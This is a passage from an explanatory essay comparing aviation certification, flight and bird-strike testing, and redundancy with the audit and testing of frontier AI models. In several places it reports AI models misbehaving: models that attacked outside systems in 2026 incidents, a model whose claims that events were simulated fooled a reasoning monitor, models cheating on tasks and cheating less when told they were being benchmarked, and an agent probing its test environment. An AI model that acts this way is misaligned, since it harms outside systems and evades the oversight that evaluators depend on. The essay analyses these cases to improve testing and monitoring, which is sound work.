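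Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They describe AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible for now, and the dates they give for reaching these two levels assume large investments. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a leading AI company, so finding enough qualified auditors may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

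The paper's appendix on aviation draws its main lessons from the 737 MAX. Auditors must be truly independent of the company and understand the technology well enough to avoid becoming "rubber stamps". Government agencies that cannot match private salaries find it hard to maintain that expertise, so Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision.

The MAX case is clearer evidence for independence than for private auditors, because Boeing's authorised employees were also private experts under public supervision. An outside firm is further from the company's managers, but it may still want to keep a valuable client. The paper acknowledges this problem in its discussion of Enron, which paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before it collapsed. The paper calls for research into other ways of paying auditors, and would not allow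 companies to pay for their own AAL-3 audits. Some of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

### What outsiders inspect today

Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028, and until then outside inspection in the United States will remain largely voluntary.

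In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessors worked with public information or tested models by sending questions through an API and reading the answers. Assessors who got access before a release rarely got it more than a few weeks ahead. The British and American government institutes sometimes had deeper access, as did METR and Apollo Research in a few trials. Assessors almost never saw training data or a model's inner workings. Brundage and colleagues knew of no established practice of examining a company's safety culture or internal procedures.

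Even simple tests can go wrong for practical reasons. Assessors have faced strict limits on how many questions they can send, and companies have updated models during testing, which invalidated earlier results. An aircraft manufacturer could not normally change an aircraft after preparing it for the FAA's tests.

Companies have since allowed more access, though mainly after incidents. METR's agreement with Anthropic, for example, is closer to an accident investigation than to certification, because it began after the models had attacked outside systems.

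### Machine learning on aircraft

Aviation regulators also have to decide how to handle AI on board aircraft. DO-178C does not fit neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples. Engineers who train a network to find runways in camera images can write the requirement that it must recognise a runway, but they do not write the steps for doing so. Training adjusts a huge number of weights, and nobody can identify which ones carry out a particular requirement.

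Engineers learn little about such a network from the standard's tests. Most of its code is repetitive arithmetic, so processing a single photograph might run nearly every line without testing how the network handles fog or snow. Zietsman quotes a European study that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". He also objects that AI models can give different answers to the same question, as many chatbots do. Engineers can make an aircraft's network give the same output for the same input every time, but they still could not trace its behaviour to written requirements.

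The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is introducing AI guidance in stages. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) reports that EASA published guidance in 2021 on Level 1 systems, which assist people, and added Level 2 systems, which share work with people, in a 2023 draft. EASA planned guidance for 2028 on Level 3 systems, which act without human intervention. In 2025, it proposed more formal guidance on trustworthy AI, and EUROCAE, a European standards body, was aiming to finish a dedicated standard, ED-324, by December 2026.

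The European approach replaces much of the tracing of code with evidence about data and performance. For the runway detector, engineers would first define the conditions in which it must work, such as the types of runway, weather and light. They would then show that the training images cover those conditions and record where the images came from. After training, they would measure the error rate on separate images and check that the network performs equally well on the aircraft's computer. This evidence depends on the list of conditions being complete. If the engineers left out snow, a low error rate on clear days would not show that the detector works in snow.

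In its 2024 roadmap for AI, the FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses and rely on existing safety methods where it can. It also distinguishes systems that finish learning before approval from those that keep learning in service. Engineers can test the first kind and treat any retraining as a new version, but the second kind could change after every flight. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the FAA treats AI as a tool for which people remain responsible.

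These proposals would be difficult to apply to frontier models. A runway detector performs one task, so its designers can at least try to list the conditions it will operate in. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so no company could draw up a similar list. Zietsman suggests instead checking the written instructions given to an AI agent, since they can state what the agent may do and how someone will verify its work. But he is promoting his own framework for this, and an agent may ignore even excellent instructions.

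### When the model changes

The most practical objection to AI audits is that they go out of date. A company may retrain a model, give it a new tool or loosen a filter soon after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues accept that such changes can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. Annual audits like those Illinois requires could miss several new models between visits.

Under one proposal, auditors would tie each finding to stated conditions, such as the model's version and safety settings. If one of those conditions changed significantly, the approval would lapse or drop to a lower level until auditors had reviewed the change. Once or twice a year, they would examine things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions. New models and serious incidents would prompt extra reviews, and auditors would use software to monitor continuously for smaller changes.

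Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer must submit new evidence for any major change to a design. If the change undermines the assumptions behind the original approval, it automatically counts as significant, and the affected parts generally have to meet the latest standards. But aircraft designs change far less often than AI models, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change to a model must be to require another audit.

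These reviews also depend on someone reporting the change. When Boeing expanded MCAS, the staff deciding on pilot training did not hear about it, and when workers opened the door panel, nobody made the record that would have led to an inspection. AI auditors would need their own means of detecting updates. At AAL-2, for example, they would compare statistical patterns in a model's output to check that the version on sale is the one they tested.

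Someone also has to decide which changes to an AI system invalidate an earlier audit. Zietsman describes a precedent in DO-330, a companion standard for the tools that engineers use to build and check aviation software. A company that wants to use an approved tool in a new setting must show that the new setting is equivalent to the old one, or the approval no longer applies. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would have to show that an update was harmless before relying on an earlier audit. To keep the work manageable, the developer could run an agreed set of automated tests after each minor update and save the full review for new models.

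## What testing before service can prove

An AI developer that reruns its tests after every update needs to know roughly how much passing them proves. Aviation engineers have faced the same problem for decades. Their tests catch many faults before an aircraft carries passengers, but testing alone cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that regulators require.

### Flight tests and structural rigs

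Every aircraft has an envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads that its designers meant it to handle. O’Connor, a former US Air Force flight-test engineer, says that test crews start in the "heart of the envelope", where they trust the design and the computer models most. After taxiing slowly and then fast, they often limit the first flight to a take-off, a short trip around the landing pattern and a landing. They then try more demanding conditions in small steps until they have shown that the aircraft is safe at its design limits. The results determine the limits that ordinary pilots must observe.

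Raising the speed in small steps works because an aircraft usually behaves much the same at 300 knots as at 290. Engineers can watch how quickly vibrations die away at each step and stop the test if the trend looks bad.

Engineers use hydraulic jacks to bend the wings of an airframe that will never fly. The structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. When Airbus tested the A380 in 2006, a wing broke at about 1.45 times that load, and Airbus strengthened the design. Engineers put another airframe through simulated flights faster than any airline could fly them, so that fatigue cracks appear on the rig before they appear in service. But a rig applies only the loads that engineers have thought of. Pressure tests on the de Havilland Comet did not reveal the fatigue that later destroyed two of the aircraft.

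### Firing birds into engines

Aircraft engines have to survive swallowing birds because their makers can't keep birds out with a grille. Downer explains in *Epistemological Chicken* (2009) that any grille strong enough to stop a bird would block the airflow and might break off into the blades.

To test how a jet engine withstands bird strikes, engineers bolt it to an outdoor stand, run it up to full power and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. When Downer was writing, a new design had to undergo a test with a single four-pound bird, or an eight-pound one if the engine was very large. It also had to undergo tests with a volley of eight birds weighing a pound and a half each and another of sixteen weighing three ounces each. The single large bird may wreck the engine, but the engine must not catch fire or throw broken blades through its casing, and the operator must be able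 to shut it down. After the smaller birds, it must run for at least five minutes and lose no more than a quarter of its power.

Discover magazine describes a test of the General Electric engine for the Boeing 787. Technicians loaded four thawed geese into a 50-foot tube and fired them together at 205 miles per hour. None of the front fan blades broke, and the engine passed.

Manufacturers are supposed to look for the harshest test conditions. The FAA's *AC 33.76-1B* (2023), a guidance document, recommends that they first identify what would limit the engine's ability to survive a bird strike. In most modern airliner engines, this is the stress on the front edge of a fan blade.

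People have argued about nearly every detail of these tests:

- The rules set the birds' weight but not their species. Testers often use chickens, which are cheap but seldom meet a jet engine in the wild. Birds of the same weight differ in shape and density, which can change the damage they do.
- Sixteen small birds may be too few. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas.
- Testers fired the birds at about 200 knots, although aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replied that faster birds would put less stress on the most vulnerable part of the blade. The pilots' union called this an unproven assumption.
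- The FAA prefers freshly killed birds, because a frozen one may still contain ice or may have dried out while thawing.

The result of a bird-strike test on an engine can be disputed. If two birds hit the same blade and the engine fails, the FAA may decide the test was unrepresentative and allow another.

### What the bird tests missed

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese about 2,800 feet above New York. Each engine took in at least two birds weighing about eight pounds apiece, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

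According to the investigators' conclusions in the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings*, the plane's engines had met every bird-strike rule in force when the FAA certified them. But the largest bird in their certification tests weighed four pounds, according to the aviation news service AIN (2010). A later test for flocks of large birds did not apply to engines of this size.

The accident also showed that testing an engine at full power can make a bird strike easier on its core, the part behind the fan where the fuel burns. A fast-spinning fan flings most of a bird outwards, away from the core. At a lower fan speed and a higher airspeed, more of the bird enters the core. The standard test for small and medium birds ran the fan at 100% of its take-off speed. This was tougher on the fan blades, but the fan on flight 1549 was turning at about 82%, a typical setting for a climb.

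In 2010 the NTSB recommended running bird-strike tests on engines at a lower fan speed. The FAA added such a test 13 years later in *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023). Engineers now also fire a bird into the engine's core at 261 knots, with the fan at the lowest speed expected as the aircraft climbs through 3,000 feet.

Imperfect tests still seem to help. AIA, the American aerospace manufacturers' association, found that engines certified to newer bird-strike standards lose power much less often. Newer engines also differ in other ways, so the tests may not explain all of the improvement.

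### The problem of relevance

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the problem of relevance. A test is useful only if it resembles real service in the ways that matter, and nobody can list all the ways that might matter. Downer gives the example of a white engine and a blue one, where the paint almost certainly makes no difference. But a test differs from service in countless small ways, and engineers have to decide which to ignore. For years, the differences they ignored included the one between full power and climbing power.

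Even a test with a real goose shows only how an engine responds to that goose hitting that part of the fan. A standard artificial bird is less realistic but lets engineers compare engines, and the FAA's 2023 rule allows artificial birds in the new test.

Engineers can usually get by without proving that their tests cover every condition a product will meet in service. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) agrees with the historian Edward Constant that "most of our stuff works most of the time," but argues that this isn't good enough for airliners. The FAA expects each safety-critical system to average more than a billion flight hours between failures. If the tests leave out a condition that arises once in a million hours and always causes a failure, the system could pass every test and still fail a thousand times too often, a gap that would hardly matter for a kitchen appliance.

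### The arithmetic of clean hours

Even a perfectly realistic test would take far too long. Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Engineers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ must test for long enough that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean run. That means e^(−λt) = 0.05, which gives λt ≈ 3, or:

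t ≈ 3/λ

For a target of one failure per billion hours, the required test time is about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for a single unit. A thousand units running side by side would still need about 340 years. If one of them failed, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

Downer gives a lower figure of 114,000 years, taken from the computer scientist John Rushby, which is a billion hours expressed in years. A test of that length without a failure would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a system that failed once per billion hours on average would have a 37% chance of passing it.

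The rules on bird strikes to engines aim to limit power loss in more than one engine to one case per 100 million flights, according to the FAA (2013). Showing this directly would take about 300 million flights without such a loss. Firing a few volleys of birds into an engine can show only that it survives certain collisions, so engineers have to estimate the rate of power loss using data on how often aircraft meet birds.

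In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered a tester who starts out knowing nothing about a system and treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the tester should put the chance of another s failure-free hours at t/(t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only even odds of surviving another thousand, though they give about a 99% chance of surviving the next ten.

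A tester with good reason to expect a reliable system, such as long experience with a similar one, can be more optimistic. But for a target as strict as one failure in a billion hours, nearly all the confidence would have to come from that earlier knowledge, because a test lasting a few years would add very little.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993. They found that engineers would need an impractical amount of testing even if they fixed each bug as it appeared and projected the improvement forward.

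Aviation regulators therefore rely on calculation as well as testing. The main method is to multiply the failure rates of duplicated parts, which requires its own assumptions.

### Applying the formula to AI

For an AI model, testers can count tasks instead of hours. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of tasks, the chance that it does nothing harmful in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, at 95% confidence, therefore takes about 30,000 tests with no harmful result. This is a modest standard for a popular product, because at a million tasks a day a behaviour that rare would still occur about 100 times daily.

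AI testers have some big advantages over engine makers. They can copy a model exactly and run thousands of copies at once. A failed test destroys nothing as long as the model is properly isolated, whereas an engine maker has to sacrifice hardware worth millions. AI testers can also choose where to focus their effort. For example, AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that runs a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

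The advantage shrinks as tasks get longer. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The table shows how long testing would take with 1,000 copies running at once.

| Behaviour to rule out | Clean tests needed | If each takes 10 minutes | If each takes 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 | 5 hours | 25 days |
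| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 weeks | 7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 57 years | 6,800 years |

More computers would reduce these times, but somebody would have to pay for them.

Testers can also search for failures deliberately, by writing a prompt that creates a one-in-a-million situation or by having another AI model try thousands of variations. This is the most efficient way to find faults. But a search that finds nothing does not establish a failure rate, because the testers may have looked in the wrong place. The bird tests, for example, were meant to find the worst case, but for years they found it for the wrong part of the engine.

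The formula also holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use and are run with the settings used in practice. Running the same prompt 30,000 times would give precise information about that prompt and very little about anything else. Testers usually limit how much computing an agent may use on a task, and AISI found that raising the limit changed what agents appeared able to do. A user who allows more computing may therefore have a more capable agent than the one that passed the tests.

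The grader, often another AI model, must also notice every failure. If it misses half of them, testers need twice as many clean results for the same confidence. Anthropic tested software that monitors a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the software also treated the model's claims that everything was simulated as true.

### Clean results before a bad summer

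Anthropic audited its models before releasing them, but acknowledged in September 2026 that these audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that summer's incidents revealed. It had seen milder forms of the same behaviour. But it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits and that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet.

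Like the bird tests, these tests were plausible but left out a combination of conditions that turned out to matter. Anthropic has since added such an exercise, but expects that other gaps remain. It says that building tests that give a representative picture of a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

### When the model suspects a test

An aircraft engine runs the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognizes that it might be in a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

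On 2 December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model acts as its developers and users intend.

That figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. The suspicion was correct, since the model was in an alignment evaluation, and the model may have considered the possibility without believing it. The figure would be much less worrying if the model had the same thought just as often in ordinary work, or if the thought never affected what it did.

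There is some evidence that models act differently when they think they are being tested. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), discusses Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript. The judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test, and that this had affected a substantive choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. These scores depend on imperfect tools, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

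*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, a closely related model, using a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

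The post calls its findings very tentative. The experiment used a single task, and the added line may have worked partly as a reminder to behave. But if the difference is real, someone who tested only with the line included would have underestimated the cheating rate almost fivefold.

Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across most of peralice's benchmark, but it still exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice suspected that the model had mainly become better at avoiding obvious opportunities to cheat.

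Evaluation awareness undermines the 3/λ formula, which assumes that test runs and real tasks come from the same population. In the most pessimistic case, a model's behaviour when it suspects a test provides no information about its behaviour otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of 30,000 clean runs, only the other 1,200 are informative. Those runs can rule out a behaviour that occurs at least once in 400 tasks, instead of once in 10,000. Restoring the once-in-10,000 limit would take 750,000 clean runs.

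The true loss is probably smaller, since a model that behaves well when it suspects a test is likely to have some of the same habits elsewhere, but nobody knows how much smaller. Reading the transcripts may not settle this, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

Volkswagen programmed some diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road and found that emissions were higher there than in the tests. AI developers may unintentionally produce systems that likewise detect tests and behave better during them.

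### Making the evidence better

Evaluation awareness weakens good test results more than bad ones. A model has a reason to behave well if it suspects it is being tested, so bad behaviour is still informative. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. The failure rate may be different in real use, but a developer would be unwise to dismiss the failure for that reason.

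The most promising response to this problem is to build tests from real use. A developer can take stored tasks from users, with permission and with private details removed, and give them to a new model. Real requests have the typing errors, half-finished files and odd digressions that invented ones tend to lack, so they contain fewer clues that they are tests. They also better represent what people ask for, which helps with the problem of relevance.

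Some evidence suggests that realistic tests are possible. In earlier work on coding assistants, AISI's researchers built a simulated workplace, and none of the models they tested could reliably tell its transcripts from real ones. But those models were older and less suspicious than Mythos 5.2. Details of the test environment can also reveal that it is a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the organisation's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of its research.

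Stored tasks have a more basic limit. Once the new model does something the old one didn't, the record no longer contains the result, so another program has to simulate it. Ordinary use also contains very few situations like the summer's incidents, so testers would still have to construct those.

Developers can also directly measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by running the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did. Cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same either way. If a model behaved almost the same in both versions of hundreds of varied tasks, its clean results would be much more convincing. Anthropic already asks Claude for this consistency in its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should act. A developer can't confirm it completely, though, because even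 the version with no obvious signs is a test.

O'Connor suggests widening an AI system's permitted uses in steps, as flight testers do with an aircraft's. A company might first let an agent read files, then edit them, and only later give it internet access or let it work overnight. He acknowledges that an AI system's operating conditions vary in many more ways than an aircraft's, and that similar inputs can produce quite different results. Success at one step is therefore weaker evidence about the next than it would be for an aircraft.

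Still, a gradual release tries the agent on real tasks, which no laboratory test can do. If an agent completed 30,000 varied tasks for its first users without a harmful action, the company could rule out a rate of one harmful action per 10,000 tasks for that kind of work, provided it would have noticed the failures. Those first users would bear the risk in the meantime, so the agent's early permissions would have to be narrow enough that a failure did little damage.

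## Redundancy and failures that share a cause

Nobody can test an aircraft system for billions of hours, so engineers rely partly on calculation to show that it meets the required failure rate. If either of two elements can do the whole job, the system fails only when both fail. Engineers can then test each element to a modest standard and multiply their failure probabilities to get the probability that the system fails.

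### The arithmetic of spares

Suppose each element has a 0.0001 probability of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one element does not make the other's more likely, the chance of losing both is:

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

On paper, the spare cuts the system's chance of failure from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, without any extra testing. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that this made redundancy a way of proving reliability as well as achieving it, because regulators could accept figures that no laboratory could measure directly. He traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a dependable computer out of unreliable vacuum tubes. In 1956, von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to several machines and taking the majority answer.

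But some failures have a cause that hits both elements at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If β is the share of failures of this kind and p is each element's probability of failing, the chance of losing both is about:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers shared causes, and the squared term covers coincidences. With p at 0.0001, even a small β dominates the result.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance of losing both elements | Compared with full independence |
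|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | As calculated |
| 0.01% | 1 in 50 million | 2 times worse |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | About 100 times worse |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | About 1,000 times worse |

Adding more spares barely helps. If β is 1% and the shared cause also disables a third element, the chance of losing all three is still about one in a million, whereas it would be one in a trillion if the elements failed independently. With that β, no number of spares can make the system more than about a hundred times as reliable as a single element.

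Downer points out that engineers can't measure β by testing the elements together, because joint failures are too rare to show up in any practical test. This is the same problem that redundancy was supposed to solve.

### Four engines and three hydraulic systems

On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into ash from Mount Galunggung, an Indonesian volcano, and all four engines stopped. The crew glided down and restarted one engine at about 13,000 feet, then the others, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-236B G-BDXH, Thursday 24 June 1982*. They landed at Jakarta, and all 262 people aboard survived.

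A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine. The industry had considered the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. That was reasonable for worn bearings and cracked blades, which tend to affect one engine at a time. But nobody had considered that volcanic ash could stop all four engines, because they drew in the same air.

A shared cause can also start inside the aircraft. On 19 July 1989, a fan disk burst in the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces, which were too heavy to move by hand. The crew, with help from an off-duty instructor, steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people aboard, 111 died, according to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas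 DC-10-10*.

The hydraulic systems had separate fluid and separate pumps with different power sources. But the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10* explains that their lines ran close together in the tail, where space was limited, so one burst could reach them all. A 747 had crashed in Japan in 1985 for a similar reason. A bulkhead ruptured in the tail, where all four hydraulic systems came together, and the aircraft lost the fluid from all of them.

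Maintenance can also cause redundant parts to fail together. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which multiple engines failed because the same mechanics had left the same oil seals out of all three.

Extra elements can even make an aircraft more dangerous. Downer imagines engines that each have a one in ten chance of failing on a flight, with one in ten of those failures being an explosion that destroys the aircraft. If the aircraft can fly on a single engine, the chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. Having four engines almost eliminates the risk of losing all power, but it doubles the number that could explode. Boeing has used the same reasoning, with far smaller probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines.

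### How designers keep spares apart

The simplest defence against a shared cause of failure is to keep redundant parts far apart. After the Sioux City crash, the FAA revised its guidance on where fragments of a burst engine may fly, which helps designers to separate or shield vital lines. Deciding how much separation is enough still takes judgement. Downer reports that American and European regulators interpreted an identically worded rule on the 747-400's wiring differently, and that Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in certification.

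Keeping backup computers physically apart doesn't protect against software errors, because identical programs contain identical mistakes. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996 after its guidance software produced a number too large for the system to handle. The backup computer was identical and failed in the same way within milliseconds.

Airbus and Boeing therefore use dissimilar computers in their fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. In the Airbus system, two computers with different software check each other (Bishop, 1995, *Review of Software Design Diversity*). If their results differ by more than a set margin, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over.

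The Boeing 777 has three main flight computers, each containing three different makes of processor. Different compilers translate the same source code into machine instructions for these processors. This variety protects the aircraft against a faulty chip or compiler, but a mistake in the source code would reach all nine processors.

Designers can also use different kinds of measurement. Some aircraft work out their altitude from air pressure, radar and GPS, which are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Dissimilar programs alone would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because the software followed a flawed specification that relied on a single sensor.

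Regulators also limit how far a twin-engined airliner may fly from a suitable airport, under rules known as ETOPS. The traditional American limit was 60 minutes' flying time on one engine, but regulators now allow three hours or more for aircraft and airlines that meet stricter standards. If one engine fails, halving the flying time to the nearest runway roughly halves the chance that the other will fail independently on the way.

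A time limit is less useful when a single cause can stop both engines. In 2001, a fuel leak near one engine of an Airbus A330 drained the fuel for both, and the crew had to glide to the Azores. The ETOPS rules do address one shared cause, careless maintenance, by barring the same person from doing the same job on both engines.

All these arrangements need a part that compares the elements or switches between them. Designers cannot keep adding backups for that part, because each backup would need its own switch, so they try to make the part simple enough to trust.

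### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, a kind of redundancy for software. Separate teams would write programs to the same specification, and a voting system would take the majority answer. The method depended on the teams making different mistakes.

In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for the same simplified missile-defence problem, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Every program passed 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then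 ran all of them on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a trusted 28th program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply about 126 such cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were errors in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a single teacher or course can't explain them.

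Programs written by people who never meet may still fail together, because some cases are hard for everybody. Suppose 1% of cases are hard, and each program gets a tenth of those wrong and everything else right. Each program then fails once in 1,000 cases, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million cases. The actual rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or once in 10,000. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a general version of this argument in 1985. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later refined it, showing that programs could fail together even less often than if their failures were independent, provided the programmers used methods that made different cases hard.

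### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment had measured casual classroom programming. They said a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA researchers had never tested whether their programs failed independently. Where UCLA had published failure rates, its programs were less reliable than the students'. Knight and Leveson also objected that one UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left little room for the programs to differ. Their best evidence was a NASA project in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. The NASA group,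 which included one of the critics, also found that the failures were not independent.

The critics were partly right about the process. Bishop reports that later experiments with stricter methods produced fewer shared faults, none of which affected more than two programs. He also thinks the missile problem may have been close to a worst case. It combines many conditions in a way that can hide an error until the other conditions expose it, which tends to expose errors in several programs at once. But Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and they were right.

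### What diversity still buys

*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reanalysed the data from the 27 programs. On average, three programs voting together failed about 19 times less often than one program alone. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been roughly 600-fold. In the NASA data, the improvement ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold, depending on operating conditions.

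A nineteenfold improvement is large, but nobody could have predicted it from the individual programs. It is also unclear whether voting helps more or less as programs get better. Removing the worst of the 27 programs eventually made voting more valuable, but in the NASA data, voting tended to help less when the programs were more reliable.

Diversity also helps testers find faults with little effort before a system enters service. They can run two programs on the same cases and investigate every disagreement, without working out the right answers in advance. In one experiment with nuclear-reactor software, this method found 31 of 33 distinct faults.

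Unlike an airliner in mid-air, an AI agent can usually stop safely. A system that can do this can instead run two programs and halt whenever they disagree, so that it is dangerous only if both are wrong. Bishop calculates that if each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, such a pair has a 99% chance of being safe, compared with 97% for three programs that vote.

### When AI models make the same mistake

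In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with a prediction of about 115.

The agents' most common mistake was also geometric. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a line, that circle can be enormous even though a much smaller one would contain them.

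Using agents from different companies often didn't prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that came from different agent systems and had each failed at least once. In more than half of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues regard as strong evidence for the method. That drop overstates the benefit, because one of the 48 programs accounted for 10,469 failures and the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting helped mostly by overruling that one bad program, which an entry test of 1,000 cases would almost certainly have rejected.

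In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

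In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

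Some of that agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the official answer is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, which would make the most accurate models look especially alike. The models are also old by now, but newer work has found much the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but voting could not identify which one.

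This is a problem for developers who use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge gives too much credit to less accurate models, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, warns that coming from different companies is weak evidence that models are independent, since the companies train on overlapping public data.

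None of these studies measured whether two safeguards miss the same attack. The 60% and 87% figures are a good reason not to assume that β is small for AI safeguards, but they are not suitable estimates of it, because a filter does a different job from a model answering law questions.

### Layers of AI safeguards

AI companies call their version of redundancy "defence in depth". They train a model to refuse harmful tasks. They also filter its inputs and outputs, monitor what it does, disconnect it from the internet during risky work, and have people review important actions.

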